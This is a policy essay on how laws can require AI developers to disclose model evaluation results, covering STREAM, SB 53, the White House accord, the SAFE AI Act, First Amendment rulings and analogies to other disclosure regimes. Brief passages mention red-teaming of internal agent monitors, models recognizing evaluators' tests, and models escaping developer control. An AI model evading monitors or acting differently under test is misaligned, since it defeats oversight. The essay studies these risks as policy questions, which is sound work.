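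| **Materiality test** | Not caught | Visible if the settings are material | Breach, but hidden | Breach under a strict standard, but hidden | Decide that the result is unimportant |
| **Reasons for the conclusion** | Visible as a gap in the argument | Often visible | Makes the report misleading, but hidden | Not caught | Write a plausible argument without the contrary evidence |
| **Raw data** | Visible in a complete test log | Visible | Visible if the data are complete | Probably visible | Hand over too little, or far too much |
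| **Follow-up questions** | Visible if someone asks | Visible if someone asks | The developer must disclose or lie | May come to light in a new search | Read the question narrowly |

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere, is the most developed template for reporting evaluation results. Under its 28 criteria, a report should state, for example, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, how people score on the same test, and the results under alternative conditions. These facts exist for almost any test, so the list does not go out of date each time a new test appears.

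STREAM also calls for the developer to state in advance what score would be decisive. In one of its sample answers, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, because undergraduates without that expertise score 60%. A higher score would mean that the model needs more testing, but would not prove that it has those skills.

Reed and colleagues graded the three 2025 reports against STREAM. None of the reports fully described its elicitation, gave a sample question, or said what evidence would disprove its conclusions. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on three more, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. All three graders had helped write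 STREAM, and the grading took some judgment, but they invited the companies to object before finishing. The reports came out before STREAM, so they are evidence of what developers leave out without a template.

A template helps expose a weak test, because the developer has to report how many attempts it made, but it doesn't make the test better. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard, STREAM, even if the evaluation was "highly flawed". STREAM also applies only to tests that a developer reports, so a legislature that wanted to catch missing tests would have to add a heading for each danger. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, although its creators think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

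A disclosure template that lists specific dangers omits any that its drafters did not foresee. A duty to report every material result covers those dangers too, provided the developer has noticed them. The weakness of this duty is that the developer is the first to judge what is material, and staff who want to release a model may convince themselves that an odd result is a fluke.

A legislature could limit that discretion by automatically treating some results as material. These might include any result that crossed a threshold in the developer's framework, delayed a release, or led the company to add a safeguard. This test relies on what the company did in response to the result, which is harder to dispute later than what it thought. But the test could also give staff a reason not to react to a worrying result, so it would work best if it added to the general duty rather than replacing it.

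A law can require the developer to explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would change its mind, as the EU's Code of Practice does. If the developer never tested network attacks, its explanation will have a gap. If it relied on ten low-effort attempts, an expert can ask why a real attacker would stop at ten.

Requiring a developer to give reasons also narrows the gap that *Macquarie* left for pure omissions. A developer that has to argue that its model cannot break into networks must address the subject, and if it knows about a successful attack and leaves it out, its argument becomes a half-truth.

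But the developer writes the argument. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, distinguish disclosure, which lets people see the thing itself, from explanation, in which the company under scrutiny decides what to describe and how. They argue that explanation has gradually replaced disclosure in debates about AI, that nobody outside checks the explanations, and that this lets companies keep more secrets while appearing open. They cite the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which an algorithm disproportionately flagged families with a migration background. People who challenged the decisions were told that officials could not see the algorithm's inputs.

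Busuioc and colleagues wrote about the draft AI Act before the EU adopted the current duties on evaluation results, so not every detail of their criticism applies to the final law. But the criticism fits rather well when a transparency report contains only summaries.

**Raw data.** Their preference for disclosure supports disclosing the underlying records, such as test logs and transcripts. Raw data is the only one of the five techniques with a good chance of revealing the lost result without anyone asking the right question. The result never reached the people writing the report, but it should still be in the system that ran the test. A complete log would also show which tests the developer never ran.

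Raw records still reflect the developer's choice of tasks, tools and number of attempts, so even an accurate transcript of a weak test is weak evidence about the model. Someone also has to read the records, and for most readers 50,000 pages of logs would be no more useful than the complex formula in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case. Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure is not enough unless someone examines it. It is probably best to require the developer's reasons as well as the records, so that readers can use the reasons to find their way through the records and check whether the records support them.

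A regulator that can ask follow-up questions, as the EU's AI Office can, does not need a perfect list in the statute. It can read a report, notice that the number of attempts is missing, and request it. If it asked more broadly about every attempt at a network attack, it could even prompt the careful developer to find its lost file.

The drawback is that officials will not ask about an ability they do not suspect a model has developed. Members of the public cannot use this technique unless the law gives them a right to request information, like the one in the US Freedom of Information Act.

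The five techniques work much better together than separately, because each has a weakness where another is fairly strong. None of them makes a developer look for an ability it has not thought of, so the law still needs a duty to inquire.

### Models that only the developer uses

The problem of unlisted results is worse for unreleased models, because outside researchers can at least try a released model themselves. Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, produce training data and test other models, sometimes long before release.

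Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal use a developer must give. They propose questions about the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. For example, they would ask what proportion of changes to the system for training new models a human expert reviews, whether the models usually work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of the computing power used to run models inside the company goes to these internal models.

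Most of these questions, such as whether a company reviews half the changes, can be answered whatever the model turns out to be able to do. They therefore stay useful longer than a named benchmark. Charnock and colleagues note that two benchmarks they recommend for automated AI research may already be close to saturation. None of the four disclosures they would put first requires a benchmark score.

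Some of their other questions leave more to the company's judgment. One calls for scores on a few public benchmarks that the developer itself considers relevant to automating AI research, which again lets the developer choose the test. Charnock and colleagues also want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The 90-day deadline is easy to enforce, but an earlier report depends on the company noticing the change and admitting that it was significant.

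Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could be used against them later. That seems too optimistic, because a false record endangers a company only if the truth comes out, and the truth may never leave the company. They also cite the concern that pressure to publish could discourage a developer from examining its own practices closely.

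Their better evidence comes from cases where companies gave outsiders access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. Outside checks of internal models are therefore practical, at least when a company agrees to them.

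### Auditors under the White House accord

If outsiders obtain the information themselves, the legislature does not have to describe it in advance, because they can choose the test after seeing the model. The United States now has a voluntary version of this idea, which has started, and a compulsory version, which is still a draft.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

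Under the accord's wording, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses only whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

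An auditor with this job could well discover the lost result, because a reporting system that loses a dangerous finding is not working as intended. The auditor would catch the missing or weak test only if the company had meant to test network attacks properly. SB 53 has much the same gap. The auditor might also see the withheld result and object, but the accord has auditors report to the company's own board committee, so the public and the government could remain unaware of it.

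The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
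- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. That may do no harm, since a good auditor could help improve the standards. But Stan also reports that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. As of 6 December, the accord did not require the auditors' findings to be published.

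### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would make government testing compulsory. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

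Two competing bills would leave the testing to private organizations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised the bill.

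In the first two test cases, where the developer had never tested network attacks or had tested them badly, a government evaluator could run a better test. The evaluator might also rediscover an ability that the developer had hidden, or one whose test result the developer had lost. But it might fail where the developer's second team had succeeded, especially with less time or weaker tools, so it would need to see the developer's records as well as have access to the model.

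Some in the industry now accept that kind of access, at least in principle. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An employee can look through old test results and overhear that a second team got a different answer.

Wide access raises a constitutional problem, however, because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI on a bill that Anthropic had circulated earlier in the autumn. Bullock thought its provisions on auditors' access to information were better than those in the FRONTIER Act but still had "Fourth Amendment problems". Having officials work inside a company and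 read its files might raise constitutional problems at least as serious.

Anthropic's bill also shows how a law can depend on a list even when it seems to avoid one. Evaluators would have to warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an "imminent enumerated risk", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator might be free to look for any danger but have no duty to send an urgent warning about one that was not on the list.

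Government evaluators would face the same scientific problems. They would have to decide how many attempts to allow, and a model might recognize their tests as easily as it recognizes the developer's. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Good evaluators would also be expensive. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, with power to charge fees to large developers and to the verification organizations.

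None of these bills is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and any bill that Congress does not pass before the new session begins in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but the evaluators might not start work until July 2028.

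## How specific can a US disclosure law be under the First Amendment?

A state could close many of the gaps in SB 53 by requiring developers to publish more, such as the number of attempts in each test and their reasons for thinking a model safe. A developer could then challenge the law in court as "compelled speech", or speech that the government requires, because the First Amendment also protects the freedom to stay silent.

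The most relevant rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and from the trial courts beneath it. They concern social media, children's safety, climate reporting and AI training data, not model evaluations. They don't bind the courts that would hear a challenge to New York's RAISE Act, though judges there might find them persuasive.

### How closely courts examine a disclosure law

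Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and according to Lawfare, laws rarely survive this test.

Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, which they usually define as speech that only proposes a commercial transaction. The Ninth Circuit has stretched the definition to cover contract negotiations and product warnings. Two tests apply to commercial speech, each named after a Supreme Court case.

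*Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a New York ban on advertising that encouraged people to use more electricity. Under its test, often called intermediate scrutiny, the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

The test from *Zauderer* (1985) is easier for a state to meet. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require advertisers to add such information if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, and if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. A law requiring developers to state how many attempts a model had at a hacking test would probably pass if a court agreed to use *Zauderer*, but judges disagree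 about how far the test applies beyond misleading advertisements.

### Reports on hate speech and harm to children

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to post their terms of service. They also had to report to the state twice a year on how those terms dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, with statistics on the posts they had flagged. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) counts at least 161 separate disclosures.

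X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the trial judge applied *Zauderer* but acknowledged that the reports were not advertisements and that companies had no particular economic motive to provide them.

The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in September 2024. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024), the judges accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but held that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". They reasoned that even reporting that it had no definition of hate speech would reveal a platform's view on whether to have one. They therefore applied strict scrutiny to the reporting requirement and found that it would probably fail. X had not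 appealed over the requirement to post terms of service, which stayed in force for the time being.

The judges were worried about editorial freedom. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *9th Circuit* (2024) recounts that Judge Anthony Johnstone asked at the hearing whether California could make the San Francisco Chronicle's opinion page explain how it planned to address ideological balance. A test of whether a model can break into a network is very different from such a requirement, though a duty to report how a model handles political persuasion would be more similar.

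In August 2024 the same court had ruled on compelled risk assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess how services children were likely to use might harm them, including through harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, argued that this compelled speech. The Ninth Circuit agreed, because businesses would have to give their opinions on what might harm children, and held that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. It said the First Amendment applied even though, as California had pointed out, the assessments were confidential.

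Under *NetChoice*, a report to a regulator can raise a speech problem even if it is confidential, so the summaries that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services are not exempt just because the public never reads them. But the judges said that a duty to measure and report certain other risks might be acceptable. They objected mainly to the kind of risk involved, which was that children would see speech the state disliked. The danger that a model will help someone make a biological weapon is much easier to separate from disapproval of anyone's opinions.

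In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on parts of the Design Code, including its requirement to estimate users' ages, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). Other provisions remained blocked because of vague wording such as "best interest of children", which EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* says the legislature could easily remove. California has since replaced the whole law with AB 226, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 and which Mondaq (2026) describes as similar but stricter. The 2024 ruling on risk assessments is still a precedent.

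### X.AI v. Bonta

The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns training data. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. It lists 12 topics, among them the datasets' sources or owners, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law sets no penalty of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

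xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It has posted a summary anyway, which names broad groups such as public internet data. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) made three constitutional arguments:

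- **Speech.** The law makes xAI publish particular information because it develops AI models. xAI called this a rule based on content and viewpoint, which would trigger strict scrutiny. It added that the law would fail a more lenient test too, because consumers are "far more interested in evaluating how a model performs" than in its datasets.
- **Property.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI said that its choice of datasets was a valuable trade secret, which publication would destroy.
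- **Vagueness.** A law must give fair notice of what it requires. xAI said that AB 2013 did not make clear which systems and datasets it covered or how much detail it wanted, so developers would have to disclose too much to be safe.

Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in central California, refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces most of his reasoning on speech and vagueness. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, for example by showing whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' outputs, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to suggest this.

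Bernal was inclined to see the required information as factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. He chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test anyway, because the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. But he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries.

Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its speech claim. Evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than it needs to. But an injunction requires a likelihood of success, which xAI had not shown.

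On vagueness, Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is not very clear by itself, but he thought the precise, though not exhaustive, list that follows it was probably enough. xAI had objected that the statute does not define "dataset", but it used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. It had also asked whether the law covers systems licensed from other companies, but did not say that it had any.

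The property claim also failed at this stage. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. California argues on appeal that xAI has not identified one specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. A similar claim against SB 53 would be weaker because that law lets developers redact trade secrets.

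### The appeal

xAI appealed, and in May it told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that AB 2013 covers "classic commercial speech", a phrase from its brief that appears in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

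The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech against the government, took California's side. In its brief, summarized in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate, because such laws serve the public's interest in being informed. It found no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdens xAI's speech.

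Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) compare the summaries to an ingredient label in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* Both work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed another brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The comparison is fair for a list of broad sources. Evaluation results are more like a car's crash-test scores. xAI's own argument helps the case for disclosing them, because if consumers care mostly about how a model performs, they can use test results.

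A ruling for xAI could affect more than training data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 could all be vulnerable if the judges apply strict scrutiny and strike down AB 2013. A ruling on property or vagueness grounds would probably threaten them less. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, thought xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

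The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's challenge and cited the court's recent decisions on drug-price and climate disclosure. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty to post a summary remains in effect.

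### The climate ruling

*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided nine days before that hearing, is the best guide to how the Ninth Circuit might treat an evaluation report. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws, SB 253 and SB 261. In a 2–1 decision, the judges upheld one kind of disclosure for now and found two others probably unconstitutional.

SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they are factual, concern the company's own operations, and matter to investors. The majority compared them to product warnings and applied intermediate scrutiny. It was persuaded partly by studies that found emissions fell about 7%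 to 8% under mandatory reporting.

SB 253 also requires companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers. The majority thought these disclosures depended too much on other people's conduct to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. It did the same with SB 261, which requires companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) says the majority objected to making companies give predictive and subjective judgments about those risks and about their own strategy and future operations.

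A test score fits the first category fairly well, because it is a fact about the developer's own product that a hospital or bank choosing a model might want to know. A forecast of how many criminals will misuse the model has both features that troubled the majority, because it is a prediction and it depends on what strangers do.

A company could reasonably object even to disclosing the test score. SB 53 deals with catastrophes, and most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer, so the company could argue that a report written for them has little to do with any transaction. Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would probably be receptive, since he thought that even a company's own emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. The state could reply that customers and investors also care whether a product might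 kill people and bring lawsuits on its maker. WilmerHale expects further review of the decision, so the majority's broader view of commercial speech may not last.

### Fact and opinion in an evaluation report

A report on a single hacking test can contain almost every kind of statement that the Ninth Circuit has considered. The table gives a rough estimate of how easily a developer could challenge a duty to publish each kind.

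| Part of the report | Fact or opinion? | Risk of a successful challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, tools, budget and number of attempts | Fact | Low |
| Score, such as 3 successes in 10 attempts | Fact | Low |
| Experts' grades for a plan the model helped to write | A fact about what the experts thought | Fairly low |
| Whether the model crossed the developer's own threshold | Fact if the threshold is a number, otherwise a judgment | Moderate |
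| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Opinion | High |
| How much harm the model will do after release | Prediction | High |

Developers could also dispute the top rows, since every score involves some judgment about which tasks to use and what counts as success. But emissions figures involve judgment too, because they depend on accounting methods, and the Ninth Circuit still called them factual.

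A court can block even a requirement to disclose a plain number if the state doesn't show what purpose the number serves. A separate case, also called *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned a law on addictive social media feeds. In 2024, a trial court blocked the law's requirement that companies disclose how many minors use their services, according to Mondaq's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*.

The high-risk rows are a problem for anyone who wants to copy the EU's approach. The Code of Practice makes a developer justify its conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable, which helps expose a missing or weak test. A compulsory US version of this requirement would look a lot like SB 261. A legislature could reduce the First Amendment risk by requiring developers to publish a conclusion they have already reached for their own purposes, rather than form a new one for the state. The judges in *X Corp.* counted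 it against AB 587 that its reports did not "merely disclose existing commercial speech". But a rule limited to existing conclusions would give companies a reason to write down fewer of them.

### Is it safer to ask about the process?

Requiring a company to describe its own procedures seems like the safer choice under the First Amendment, because the company knows the facts and chooses the words, and the state does not tell it which procedures to have. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech. A developer that has to publish its safety framework can make a factual statement that it runs certain tests before each release.

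But AB 587 also required platforms to describe their procedures, and its reporting provisions probably violated the First Amendment. The state chose the categories, and platforms had to fit their policies into them. SB 53 is structured somewhat similarly, because it lists the subjects a framework must address. It also requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, and *X Corp.* distinguished the reasons for a policy from the policy itself.

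SB 53 should still fare better than AB 587, because people disagree along political lines about what counts as hate speech, while hardly anyone defends mass-casualty weapons. The hardest disclosure requirement to defend is probably the one on loss of control over a model, since a developer might regard the idea as science fiction and object to writing a protocol for it. California could answer that the developer is free to report that it found no such risk. In the climate case, the majority stressed that companies reporting their own emissions did not have to endorse the state's views.

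A process duty is therefore not automatically safer under the First Amendment than an information duty. Asking a company how it approaches catastrophic risk invites it to explain its beliefs. Asking how many times the model attempted a task requires more exact information but compels less opinion, because the answer is only a number.

A duty to run a test should raise even fewer speech problems, because it regulates conduct rather than speech. The First Amendment becomes important when the company has to report the result.

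### Vague duties and detailed ones

A developer can object that a disclosure law is too vague or that it compels speech. If a statute asks for an "adequate account of the model's dangers", the developer can argue that it can't tell what counts as adequate. If the legislature responds by requiring an opinion on each danger, the developer can argue that the state is dictating what it says.

Requiring details about measurements mostly avoids this dilemma. A requirement to report the score, tools, budget and number of attempts is clearer than a requirement to be adequate, and it doesn't compel an opinion. Bernal's order suggests that a loose word such as "summary" can survive if such a list follows it. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that these drafting choices matter more than many policymakers assume, because First Amendment doctrine is becoming less predictable.

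The First Amendment still limits how much a state can ask for. Under *Central Hudson*, a law must not be more extensive than necessary, and under *Zauderer*, it must not be unduly burdensome. A company could reasonably object to filling in dozens of items for every minor test, especially if few readers would use them. A state could more easily defend a short list for tests of the most serious dangers.

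States would also be wise to keep factual duties separate from any duty to give opinions. The Ninth Circuit has sent SB 253 back to the trial court to decide whether the rest of the law can stand without the part on suppliers and customers. If it cannot, companies could also avoid reporting their own emissions, a duty the judges had found acceptable. Even a state that eventually wins may face delay. SB 261 had been on hold for about a year when the Ninth Circuit ruled on it.

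## Which kind of duty has produced usable information?

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the longest compliance records come from disclosure laws in other fields. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must publish their results, but researchers found that they had published fewer than half on time. US manufacturers must investigate where certain minerals came from, and researchers found that most could not at first trace them. Employers in New York City must publish a bias statistic for their hiring software, but very few had done so when researchers checked.

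### Clinical trial results

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors normally have a year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. This is an information duty with a strict standard, although a sponsor can get more time in some cases, such as while it seeks approval for a new product.

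Congress could not name the outcomes of every future trial, so it made each sponsor name its own. The sponsor must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, state which outcomes it will measure, and later report a result for each. If a sponsor registers deaths within a year as the main outcome of a heart-drug trial and then reports only blood pressure, anyone can see the change. The public registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, so a sponsor cannot revise its list of outcomes unnoticed.

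In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) and late for 964. They had reported none for the other 1,523. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government had. The wording of the law can't explain that gap, because all these sponsors had the same duty. Experience probably explains some of it, since sponsors that ran many trials also did much better than those that ran few.

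DeVito and colleagues checked whether sponsors had submitted results by the deadline, not whether the results were complete or correct. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that compliance was not much better in a smaller group. Of 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health with results due in 2019 and 2020, 37 had met the requirements.

A sponsor that fails to report risks a fine of more than $10,000 a day. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

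The health department had also narrowed the duty by regulation. Its 2017 rule excused sponsors from reporting the results of trials that finished before 18 January 2017 if the FDA approved the product only afterwards. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, sued. In *Seife v. HHS* (2020), a federal judge in Manhattan held that the statute required those results and that the department could not waive them. The ruling restored the reporting duty for about a decade of trials. The statute was specific about which trials needed results, so the judge could compare the exemption with its text. A court would have less specific text to rely on if an agency interpreted "summary" in SB 53 loosely.

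An AI law could borrow the registration step. Before seeing any results, a developer would tell the regulator which evaluations it planned to run, how many attempts it would allow and what score it would find alarming. The regulator could then see if the report left out the result of a planned evaluation. This would work well for planned tests but badly for an informal experiment by a second team, which nobody would have thought to register.

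### Conflict minerals

The conflict minerals rule concerns information that companies often don't have. In 2010 Congress wanted to know whether American companies were buying tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold from mines that financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A phone manufacturer may buy parts from a firm that bought metal from a trader who bought it from a smelter, and the smelter may have mixed ore from several countries.

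The SEC therefore adopted a process duty that includes a duty to inquire. A company that needs one of these minerals for its products must make a reasonable inquiry into the mineral's country of origin. If it has reason to believe the minerals may have come from the Congo or a neighboring country, and not from scrap, it must investigate the supply chain and publish a report on what it did, but it complies even if a proper investigation teaches it nothing.

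In *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the first reports, which about 1,300 companies filed in 2014. It estimated from a sample that 67% of the companies could not determine which country their minerals came from and 30% could. The share that could tell whether their minerals came from the region rose to 49% in 2015, but reached only 56% by 2018.

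Investors who read a report that ends in "we could not determine the origin" learn that the company cannot rule out a link to the fighting. OpenAI's cybersecurity label for GPT-5.3-Codex was a similar admission. But such a report is of little use to someone who wants to buy a phone with no Congolese gold in it.

Even a successful inquiry into a mineral's country of origin may not show whether armed groups profited from it, which was the question Congress cared about most, because many mines in the region have no connection with those groups. In *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the GAO found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Congo. Reducing violence is a hard test for any disclosure law, since the fighting has many causes that no American manufacturer controls, so the reports may still have been informative.

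The D.C. Circuit held in 2014, and again in 2015, that part of the rule violated the First Amendment because it required companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". Companies still had to investigate and describe their work.

### Bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, is about as specific as a disclosure law can be. An employer that uses covered software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The city's rules give the formula. The auditor divides the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the group that it selects most often. If it picks 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is:

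30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a terrible figure and go on using the software. (Other laws against discrimination still apply.)

However, the law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgment, and each employer first decides whether its own software does. An employer whose managers can overrule the software may conclude that it has nothing to publish.

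For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

The other 373 employers may not all have broken the law. Some probably used no such software, others may have decided that theirs was outside the definition, and some may have ignored the duty. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell which explanation applies. Clinical trials, by contrast, have a public register that lists what is due.

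In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two. When the auditors made test calls about the law to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

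The law's exact formula was useful only for the few employers that accepted they were covered. SB 53 has a milder form of this problem, because outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained with enough computing power to be covered.

### What AI developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives an AI developer one point for each of 100 facts it makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

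The fall in scores exaggerates how much companies changed, because Wan and colleagues made the questions harder and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The differences in score among the 13 companies are better evidence, because all 13 were scored on the same questions in the same year. IBM's score suggests that companies can publish most of these facts, though IBM has less to lose from openness than a company whose business depends on having the best model.

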